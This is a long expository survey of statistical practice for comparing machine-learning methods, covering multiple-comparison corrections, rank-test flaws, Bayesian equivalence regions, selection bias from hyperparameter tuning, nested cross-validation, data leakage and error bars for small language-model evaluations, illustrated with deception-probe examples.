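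Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Here it accepts three differences and stops at 0.011, which is above 0.0071. To see why the limits can safely rise, suppose the two recipes are really equal on m of the ten behaviours. When the method makes its first mistake, all m of those p-values are still on the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m p-values falls below 0.05/m is at most 5%. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

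The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. It ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05/10 times its rank. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. The sixth p-value, 0.029, is below its limit of 0.030, so the method accepts six differences. These include the fifth, although its p-value of 0.028 is above its own limit of 0.025. The method accepts all six because, even if the recipes were equal on all ten behaviours, only 0.3 p-values would fall below 0.030 on average, which is 5% of six. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every kind of dependence.

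Which error rate to control depends on how much harm a false positive would do. If a company will replace its deployed probe wherever A wins, each mistake does damage, so the team should control the family-wise rate. If the team is screening thousands of SAE features for a few dozen to study more closely, a small share of false leads is acceptable, and Holm's method would discard many real ones. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher has to choose an acceptable level. This objection is weak because the family-wise rate also requires that choice.

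Some claims need no correction for multiple comparisons. If a paper claims that its method beats all four baselines, each test can use the 5% level, because all four must be significant. If the method is actually no better than one of the baselines, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all four. A paper that tests four baselines and reports whichever wins it finds does need a correction.

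In Demšar's comparison of four versions of the decision-tree program on 14 datasets, the number of significant differences depended on the choice of pairs and correction. The Friedman test detected a difference among the four versions, but the Nemenyi test, which covers all six pairs, found no significant difference between any two. When he compared only the three tuned versions with the untuned one, a Bonferroni correction gave one significant difference and Holm's method gave two. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) presents more powerful procedures than the basic ones for studies that need to compare every pair.

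### When other methods change the verdict on A and B

The Nemenyi test has a more serious flaw than low power. A method's average rank depends on every method in the study, so adding or removing other methods can change whether the difference between A and B is significant. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give an example with 20 datasets. A scores 50% on ten of them and 80% on the other ten, and B does the reverse. With only these two methods, the p-value is 1. They then add C, D and E, which all score between A and B on the first ten datasets, so B ranks four places above A there. On the other ten, no method comes between them, so A ranks only one place above B. The average gap is now 1.5 places in B's favor, which is significant because it exceeds the critical difference of 1.4.

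A researcher could produce this effect unintentionally by including weaker variants of a new method. Suppose a new probe and an old one each win on ten of 20 datasets, and the paper also tests four variants of the new probe, each slightly worse than the last. On the ten datasets where the new probe wins, its variants also beat the old probe, which finishes five places behind the new one. On the other ten, the new probe finishes second, one place behind the old one. The gap in average rank is 2, above the critical difference of 1.69 for six methods, so the new probe appears better.

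Extra methods can also hide a real difference between two others. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, B was usually better than A, and three other methods were much better than both. With 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, and the mean-rank test detected it 4.6% of the time. A and B nearly always took the last two places, so their average ranks could hardly differ by more than 1. Even without a correction for multiple comparisons, the mean-rank test required a gap of 0.98, so B had to beat A on every dataset for the test to detect the difference. With the Nemenyi value of q, the required gap would be 1.36, which is almost impossible to reach.

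The problem also occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version of it on 54 datasets, repeating the comparison with each of the ten possible pairs of additional classifiers from a group of five. The difference between the two naive Bayes methods was significant in seven cases and not in the other three, although their scores never changed. A Wilcoxon test on those two methods alone gave a p-value of 0.0002. Benavoli and colleagues recommend using the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair of methods and then correcting the p-values, for example by Holm's method. This solves the problem with few drawbacks, and average ranks can still be used to describe the results.

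### Probabilities and practical equivalence

By 2017 Demšar no longer recommended significance tests, and he co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which urges machine learning researchers to abandon them. A p-value does not give the probability that one method is better, which is what researchers want to know. Two different classifiers almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough data a test will reject the null hypothesis even if the difference is trivial. A non-significant result cannot establish that two methods are equally good. Corrections for multiple comparisons also mean that two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions if one plans four comparisons and the other plans ten.

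The alternative builds on Corani and Benavoli (2015), *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of the true difference is before the experiment, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the prior favours no particular value, the posterior is a t distribution centred on the observed average difference, and its width is the corrected standard error of Nadeau and Bengio. The earlier comparison on 1,500 transcripts had an average difference of 2.5 points and a corrected standard error of 1.38, so the probability that A is better is 95%, which is one minus half the two-sided p-value of 0.10.

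Benavoli and colleagues then add a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers they suggest one percentage point either way. In the example, the probability is about 85% that A is better by more than a point, 14% that the two are practically equivalent, and under 2% that B is better by more than a point. They declare a result only if one of these probabilities exceeds 95%, so this comparison stays undecided.

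They applied this rule to every pair of five classifiers on 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all:

| Corrected t-test | One method practically better | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the significant differences were not clearly large enough to matter. But the rule identified 74 equivalent pairs for which the test was inconclusive, though 40 of these compared a decision tree with a slightly modified version of itself.

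Defenders of significance tests can fairly reply that, with the neutral prior, the Bayesian test and the corrected t-test lead to the same decisions, as Corani and Benavoli prove. The practical gain comes from the region of equivalence, which frequentists can also use. Williams compares the region to equivalence testing, in which a researcher declares two methods equivalent if a 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the region. In the example, that interval runs from about 0 to 5 points, so this test also leaves the comparison undecided. The Bayesian test still needs the guess about the correlation between folds. Corani and Benavoli show that the standard method of estimating that correlation from the data gives zero whatever the data are.

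The disagreement matters most for multiple comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues argue that Bayesians need not worry much about them, because the null hypothesis is hardly ever exactly true and the region of practical equivalence reduces false alarms. How much the region helps depends on the sample size. With 200 transcripts and a standard error of 2.6 points, a region of one point barely matters. If two probes are equally good, the rule will still declare one of them practically better about 4% of the time, which means nearly two false alarms among 45 such pairs. The posterior is also too wide at that sample size for the rule ever to declare two probes equivalent. That would take about 5,400 transcripts with the same rate of disagreement between the probes, even if the measured difference were exactly zero. A model that analyses all the methods together and pulls their estimates towards each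 other would reduce false alarms, but both Benavoli and colleagues and Williams leave it to future work. Until then, a small team that uses these probabilities has to allow for the number of comparisons.

The width of the region is also a judgement. Williams notes that a one-point gain in accuracy matters little at 75% but removes a fifth of the errors at 95%. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand software engineering, sets the width to a tenth of the standardised difference between the two models' average scores, so the region grows with the difference it is used to assess. A team should therefore fix the width before seeing the results and justify it in terms of the application. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) also explains that A can be practically equivalent to B, and B to C, while A is better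 than C.

For several datasets, Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model. It assumes that the true differences on each dataset come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the fold results, and predicts the difference on a new dataset. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), a comparison of methods that combine several kinds of data, uses this model with a one-point region of practical equivalence. The choice of model can change the conclusion. In one comparison, a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test gave a 91% probability that a classifier was better than a decision tree. The hierarchical model, which also accounts for uncertainty within each dataset, gave a 46% probability that the classifier was better and a 51% probability that the two were practically equivalent.

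### What counts as an independent dataset

These methods all assume that each dataset is a separate piece of evidence. That was mostly reasonable for Demšar, whose datasets ranged from wine to voting records. It is much less reasonable for safety benchmarks, which may reuse prompts from an older benchmark, contain transcripts from the same model, or have labels from the same LLM judge. If a judge mislabels hesitation as deception, a probe that detects hesitation rather than deception will win on every dataset the judge labelled.

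If probe A beats probe B on all ten deception datasets, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. But if five of the datasets come from one source and five from another, and datasets from the same source always favor the same probe, there are only two independent results, and the p-value is 0.5. If the differences between the probes have a milder correlation of 0.5 within each source, the ten datasets estimate the average difference about as precisely as 3.3 independent ones would.

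Williams deals with a similar problem within a single test set. Its 20,343 examples each cover one second of mouse video, but they come from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip. Consecutive seconds are very similar, so Williams averages the scores within each combination and uses a sample size of 176. He calls this conservative because the seconds within a clip contain some separate information.

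*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares ways of finding features in language models and counts each combination of model and task, rather than each example, as one observation. This avoids the worst inflation of the sample size, but combinations can still share a model or a task, so the observations may not be independent.

A safety team can treat its benchmarks the same way, by listing where the prompts, transcripts and labels came from, averaging the differences within each source, and using the number of sources as N. What counts as a shared source depends on the claim. If the claim is about language models in general, all the transcripts from one model count as one source. With fewer than six sources, the Wilcoxon test cannot reach the 5% level, and the team should report each source's result and limit its claim to those sources.

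## 2006 to 2023: how tuning decides which method wins

Before comparing two probes, a team usually tunes them by trying several layers, random seeds and penalties on large weights, then keeping the highest-scoring version of each. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters, and the number of versions a team tries is its tuning budget.

Tuning can distort a comparison in two ways. One is selection bias, since the best-scoring version of a method owes its score partly to luck. Fresh test data corrects this. The other is that a method tuned more than its rival may win because of the extra effort, which fresh test data can't correct even if the best version of each is measured perfectly.

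### The best of many equally good settings

Suppose a team tries k settings that all have the same true accuracy, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best score stays below a given value only if all k scores do. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score lands less than x standard deviations above the truth, the probability for the best of k is Φ(x)ᵏ. The best score therefore exceeds the truth by cσ on average, where

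c = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

and φ is the density of the normal distribution. The value of c is 1.54 for ten settings and 2.51 for 100.

For a true accuracy of 0.8 on 200 transcripts, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028. The best of ten settings will score about 84.4% on average, and the best of 100 about 87.1%, even though each setting's true accuracy is 80%. A researcher who trains 100 probes and reports the best seed, or tries many attack settings and reports the highest success rate, inflates the result in the same way.

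In practice the noise is not independent, because all the settings face the same transcripts. If the sample happens to be easy, every score rises, which does not affect which setting wins. Only the noise that differs between settings causes selection bias, and its size depends on how often the settings disagree. If two equally accurate settings disagree on a fraction d of n items, the difference between their scores has variance d/n, and each setting contributes half of it. The average excess is then

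c √(d/(2n))

Two settings that are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes would disagree on 32% of items. Two versions of the same probe might disagree on only 8%, which would halve the excess.

| Settings tried | c | Excess with independent mistakes | Excess with 8% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
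| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points |

A paired test does not correct for picking the best of several settings, because pairing shrinks the standard error by the same factor as the excess accuracy that picking produces. Suppose a baseline is exactly as accurate as every setting of the new method, and any two of them disagree equally often. A two-sided test at the 5% level should then find the new method significantly better in only 2.5% of studies. If the team picks the best of ten settings and runs a paired test on the same transcripts, this rises to about 14%, and with the best of 100 it rises to about 40%.

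Some settings usually are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the settings' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise specific to each setting has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which corresponds to 8% disagreement. The best of ten settings will score about 2.7 points above the average setting, but only about 0.9 points of that lead will remain on new transcripts.

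### Tuning inside the folds

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of transcripts and report its score on another. With only 200 transcripts, a team may prefer to use cross-validation for both. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) showed that the reported score is too optimistic when it comes from the same cross-validation that chose the setting.

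Varma and Simon worked on gene-expression data, which, like probe data, has few samples and thousands of measurements for each. They generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 random numbers per sample. The classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. For two kinds of classifier, they tried a range of settings, kept the setting with the lowest cross-validated error, and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new samples.

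| Classifier | Average cross-validated error of the best setting | Average true error | Data sets where the estimate was over 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

Every fold kept its test samples out of training. The biases of 12.2 and 8.3 points came only from using all 40 samples to choose the setting.

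Nested cross-validation avoids this by treating tuning as part of training. For 200 transcripts and ten candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one fold of 20 transcripts.
2. On the other 180, run an ordinary ten-fold cross-validation for each setting and choose the best.
3. Train a probe with that setting on all 180, and test it on the 20 transcripts from step 1.
4. Repeat this for each of the ten folds and average the ten test scores.

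This takes 1,010 training runs instead of 100, which is affordable for linear probes. The ten rounds may choose different settings, so the average describes the recipe, including its tuning, rather than any particular setting. The outer folds still share training data, so a comparison of two recipes still needs a corrected test. (The nested cross-validation of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani has a different purpose, which is to estimate the uncertainty of a score.)

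On the random data, the nested error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. Varma and Simon attribute the gap to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the size of the training set cannot affect the true error when the data contain no signal. A more likely cause is that they left out one sample at a time, so the left-out sample's class was always in the minority during training. When they added a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

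*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) notes that the statistician Stone had described nested cross-validation before Varma and Simon, and credits them with showing how large the bias can be in practice. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) distinguishes between the bias caused by tuning a method and the bias caused by trying several methods and reporting the best. Nested cross-validation corrects the first. In theory it could also correct the second, by treating the choice of method as one more setting to tune, but the paper considers this computationally demanding and hard to interpret.

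Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *Overfitting in Model Selection and Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the bias on 13 benchmark data sets, using a classifier with only two hyperparameters. On every data set, tuning once on all the data gave a lower error estimate than tuning again inside each fold. The bias ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was statistically significant on 11 of the 13. It was much smaller than on Varma and Simon's random data, but often as large as the differences between competing classifiers.

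Such a bias can make one method look better than others that perform about equally well. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three classifiers inside the folds, the average ranks were almost level, at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then re-evaluated the first classifier using a shortcut that many papers on these benchmarks had taken, which is to tune on only the first five random splits and use the median settings for all the splits. Its average rank improved to 1.23, and its advantage over the other two became statistically significant in a Wilcoxon test.

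Using the same shortcut for every method would not make the comparison fair, so a team that tunes two probes in the same flawed way cannot assume that the selection bias cancels out. On five of the 13 data sets, the shortcut helped the first classifier significantly more than it helped one of its rivals. The shortcut helps most where tuning is least reliable, because taking the median of several searches hides how much their results vary.

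Tuning on too little data can also make a method worse. Cawley and Talbot gave one classifier a separate hyperparameter for each input instead of one shared by all of them. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. But on the "heart" data set its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 data sets. Tuning had fitted the extra hyperparameters to noise in the tuning score. For a probe trained on 200 transcripts, tuning one penalty may therefore work better than tuning a dozen settings.

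### How the winner depends on the budget

Even with unbiased scores, the ranking of two methods can depend on how long the team searches. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the one the team used. The scores come from validation data, which the team sets aside for choosing settings. The team tries B random settings and sorts their scores from v₁, the lowest, to v_B, the highest. The chance that the best of n random draws is no higher than vᵢ is about (i/B)ⁿ, so

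expected best of n = Σ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

Suppose five settings score 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 83%. For a budget of one, the formula gives their mean, 75%. For a budget of two, it weights the scores, in that order, by 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 77.4%. Repeating this for each budget gives a tuning curve without further training.

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network on the task of sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than about ten settings, and the neural network for larger ones. Researchers who tried five settings and researchers who tried 50 could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either group making a mistake. In another experiment, each of three methods was the best choice for some amount of computing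 time.

The comparison also depends on whether the tuning budget is measured in trials or in time. Training the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten trials of the neural network therefore take as long as 250 of logistic regression, so a time budget would favour logistic regression. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make such comparisons fair, since researchers also know from experience which settings suit a familiar method.

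If a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, the difference in budgets cannot explain the win. If the method with the large budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Readers often lack the information to tell which case applies. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings they had tried.

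Tuning curves are uncertain. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula of Dodge and colleagues gives values that are too low on average, because it can count the same setting twice. Averaging the better score over all pairs of different settings removes the bias, and in the example raises the expected best of two from 77.4% to 78.0%. The usual confidence intervals are a bigger problem. Tang and colleagues tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. With 50 trials, its 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time, because resampled scores can never exceed the best one observed, while the true distribution extends further.

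*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) shows how easily small samples can mislead. The researchers drew two samples of 25 trials for each of two text classifiers. The curves estimated from the two samples led to different conclusions about whether one classifier would ever overtake the other. This happened because the median of the best of ten trials is at the 93rd percentile of single trials, and only one or two trials out of 25 are likely to score above that.

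Lourie and colleagues solve the problem by calculating upper and lower limits for the whole distribution of single-trial scores, then raising both to the power k to get limits for the best of k. The resulting band for the median curve contains the entire true curve with exactly the stated probability if the scores vary continuously. In their main example, 48 trials per method were enough to separate two language models at every budget with 80% confidence.

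These bands account for which settings the search happened to try, but not for the limited number of validation items. With 200 transcripts and equally good settings that disagree on 8% of items, the curve would still rise by 2.2 points between one trial and ten. A team with little data should therefore treat a rising curve as a description of its search, and take its final estimate from data not used in tuning.

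### Audits that tuned the old methods properly

While some researchers were developing these tools, others re-ran published comparisons with equal tuning. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three neural network designs on three collections of text. One was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dated from 1997. The other two were more recent designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was found by an automated search. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate, several forms of regularisation and how parameters were divided within each network. One tuning run took about 1,500 trials.

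The table reports perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The published figures are for models with 24 to 28 million parameters, tested on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Melis and colleagues used 24 million parameters for all three designs.

| Design | Best earlier result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
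| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, moved from last place to first on the first collection. It also came first on the second, with a perplexity of 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the highway network. On the third, the LSTM and the highway network were level, and no model matched the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well.

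Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with new seeds to check how much of their scores was luck. The original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, the best score would have beaten the average of its reruns by more than three standard deviations, so most of the improvement from tuning was real. They concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was reliable for models trained this way. They also found that rerunning the same code with the same seed gave almost as much variation as changing the seed, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

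Audits in other fields followed. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation algorithms from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. When they tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, those methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

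In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) studied methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers on these methods had often reported more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old, but many had compared methods using different network designs or had used test data to decide when to stop training. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, chose settings by cross-validation and repeated the final training runs. They found that the improvements over time were marginal at best.

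Domain generalisation means training on several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and then performing well on a kind that was absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets, tuning each with the same random search. Ordinary training on all the data together did as well as the specialised methods. The paper also compared three ways of choosing settings, because a researcher who tunes a method on examples from the new domain has information that a real user would lack. The same problem arises when a team trains a deception probe on one kind of scenario, tests it on another, and picks the layer that works best on the second kind. The team then no longer knows how well the probe copes with unfamiliar scenarios.

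These audits show that unequal tuning can create or reverse a ranking, and did so in several unrelated fields. They do not show how often this happens in machine learning as a whole, because auditors tend to choose fields where they already suspect a problem. An auditor may also tune an old method more carefully than a new one, which would repeat the original error in favor of the old method.

### How often A has to win

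A team that tunes every method equally must still decide how many times to repeat the experiment and what to vary. Bouthillier and colleagues compared sources of variation on five tasks covering images, text and the binding of protein fragments. Resampling the data changed scores the most, while the order of training examples mattered about as much as the starting weights. They also measured the effect of random elements within training. To measure the effect of tuning, they ran three kinds of search 20 times each, with 200 trials per search.

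For the three classification tasks, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicted most of the variation from resampling the data. Much of that variation therefore came from the limited size of the test set, which retraining cannot fix. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

The ideal experiment repeats everything, including the search for settings, but this takes a lot of compute. A less demanding version searches once and repeats only the training. All its results then depend on the same search, so they are correlated, and extra repeats help less and less, as with overlapping folds. Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing only the starting weights was never much better than two ideal repeats, however many times they retrained. Changing everything except the search, including the data split and the order of examples, was as good as two to 100 ideal repeats,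 depending on the task. This takes no more compute than changing the starting weights alone, so a team that lacks the compute to repeat its search should still vary everything else.

To decide whether A is better, Bouthillier and colleagues estimate P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in one run. The team trains both methods with the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds, and counts how often A wins. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval by resampling the pairs. The criterion has two parts:

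- The lower end of the interval must be above 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation.
- The upper end must be above 0.75, so that the data are compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

They chose 0.75 because it separated published improvements from random variation on their five tasks. It takes 29 pairs of runs to detect a probability of 0.75 with a 5% risk of missing it. If A wins 20 of the 29, the estimate is 0.69 and the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86. A passes even though its estimate is below 0.75, so the second condition is weaker than it sounds.

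To meet the threshold, a method needs a true lead of 0.67 times the standard deviation of the difference between runs. For the deception probes with 200 transcripts, that standard deviation was 5.0 points, including training and test noise, so recipe A would need a true lead of about 3.4 points.

In simulations, the criterion gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the differences worth detecting. The common alternative, which averages 50 runs and requires a lead as large as a typical published improvement, gave fewer false positives but missed about 90% of those differences. It missed so many mainly because its threshold stays the same however many runs the team averages.

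These error rates and the confidence interval assume independent runs, but a team with one data set takes every split from the same examples. As with cross-validation, without new transcripts or a corrected test, the team can say only how reliably A wins on resamples of the old transcripts.

### Data leakage

Choosing settings on the test data is one form of data leakage, in which information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the training process. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. The count covers only known cases, so it does not measure how common leakage is. They sorted the cases into eight types, including duplicate examples in the training and test data, inputs that reveal the answer, and test examples that are not independent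 of the training examples.

They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. Leakage can thus reverse a comparison as well as inflate a score, because a flexible model can use leaked information that a simple one cannot.

One of the easiest mistakes with probes is to choose features before splitting the data. Suppose a team picks, from thousands of SAE features, the 16 that best separate all 200 transcripts, and then cross-validates a probe on those 16. The test labels have already influenced which features the probe uses. Varma and Simon cite earlier work on gene data in which this mistake produced estimated error rates close to zero even when the classes did not differ. To avoid it, the team has to repeat the selection inside each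 fold, using only the training data.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If 200 transcripts come from 20 scenarios, random folds will put conversations from the same scenario into both training and test sets. A probe can then do well by recognising the scenario. Keeping each scenario within a single fold prevents this, but the team then has only 20 separate situations to generalise from.

### Measuring the result when nothing changes

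Formulas for selection bias and sampling error cover only the sources of noise that a researcher has thought of. Varma and Simon instead ran the whole procedure on random data, where they knew the right answer. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models that train on their own solutions to mathematics problems. They also evaluate a copy of each model that receives none of this training, so any change they measure in the copy must come from the measurement.

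Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and counted the problems it gained and lost over three rounds of training. A common method generates one answer per problem at temperature zero, a setting that should always choose the most likely next word. When they tested the untrained copy twice this way on 200 problems, it appeared to learn six and forget nine. Most of these changes came from processing many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests ran together, and four still changed when requests ran one by one. Generating 128 answers per problem and using the share of correct ones almost eliminated the false changes.

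A second measure, meant to detect new abilities, counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. The untrained copy "gained" seven of the 25 previously unsolved problems, or 28%. It solved each of the seven only once, by luck, so requiring two correct answers reduced the false rate to zero. But this in effect tuned the rule on a single comparison. Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model from different parts of their study, which gave 110 before-and-after pairs. Across these pairs, the false rate under the stricter rule was 5.8%.

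Their replacement pools all 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. It compares each problem's results after training with this baseline, using an exact test and a correction that controls the false discovery rate. They also held out each untrained evaluation in turn, treated it as the "after" result, and found no false gains in any of the 11 cases. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the false alarm rate is zero, since 11 clean results are compatible with a false alarm in up to 24% of evaluations.

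With this test, training on solutions from a stronger model improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved performance on at most two. Xu and colleagues tested only one family of models, with short training runs, and the difference was not significant for the ten problems that the original model had never solved. They therefore do not rule out that self-training can create new abilities.

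The untrained copy also helped to show which losses were real. On 1,163 medium-difficulty problems, one form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had previously solved. The untrained copy typically lost eight over the same number of evaluations.

An untrained copy cannot show how much results vary between training runs. Xu and colleagues trained one method with three seeds and divided the number of problems lost by the number gained. The ratios were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so the method gained more problems than it lost with one seed and lost more than it gained with the other two. A small safety test was just as unreliable. Self-training appeared to reduce refusals of harmful requests by 10 points with ten prompts, but the effect disappeared with 50.

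A team comparing probes can build a similar control by entering the same recipe twice under different names. If the real comparison gives the new method 100 trials and the baseline ten, the control should give the first copy 100 and the second ten, with separate random searches. The first copy's average lead measures the effect of the larger budget alone, including any real benefit from a longer search. Shuffling the labels isolates selection bias and leakage, because no probe can then have a true accuracy above 50%. Either control needs many repeats because a single result is noisy. Xu and colleagues found that a stable estimate for their untrained model needed more than four evaluations, and that nine were enough. With linear probes, a team could run hundreds of controls, although all of them would reuse the same transcripts.

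## 2024 to 2026: error bars for small language model evaluations

A team that has tuned both methods fairly and set aside fresh test items still has to work out how precisely those items measure the result. Language model researchers have mostly skipped this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Researchers who have published advice since 2024 agree that evaluations need error bars but disagree about how to calculate them for fewer than a few hundred items.

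### Questions, answers and groups of questions

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an imaginary larger population of similar questions. The score on a question is x + ε, where x is the model's average score if it answered that question many times and ε is the luck of one answer. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the standard error of its average score is

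SE = √((Var(x) + σ²/K)/n)

where σ² is the average variance of ε. The central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is roughly normal, then gives the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the formula reduces to the √(p(1−p)/n) used earlier for the two probes.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second term. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers, but Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty, a temperature of zero turns every x into 0 or 1 and raises Var(x) to 1/4, which equals the total variance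 with one random answer per question.

The same quantities determine the smallest lead that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

δ = 2.8 √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n)

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' x values. For 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would reduce δ from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Correcting an arithmetic error in ω² changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points.

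These formulas assume independent questions, but many evaluations ask several questions about the same passage or scenario. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding the covariance within each group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, three times the ordinary one.

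If every group has m items, and any two scores in a group have correlation r, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the 200 transcripts in the probe example came from 20 scenarios, with ten transcripts each. The comparison uses the item-by-item differences between the probes, so a scenario's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both. But if those differences have a correlation of 0.2 within scenarios, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The standard error of probe A's 6-point lead rises from 2.6 to 4.4 points, and the interval widens from [0.9, 11.1] to [−2.6, 14.6].

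### No failures in 50 trials

Suppose a model faces 50 independent attempts to make it misbehave and resists them all. The observed failure rate p is 0, so √(p(1−p)/n) is also 0, and the usual interval has zero width. Yet a model with a true failure rate of 5.8% would pass all 50 trials 5% of the time, because 0.942⁵⁰ is 0.05. The data therefore allow a rate near 6%. (As a shortcut, this upper limit is about 3/n.)

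The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed one. It contains every rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1−p)/n)

With no failures in 50 trials, this simplifies to 50p ≤ 3.84(1 − p), so the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. The upper limit is above 5.8% because a 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

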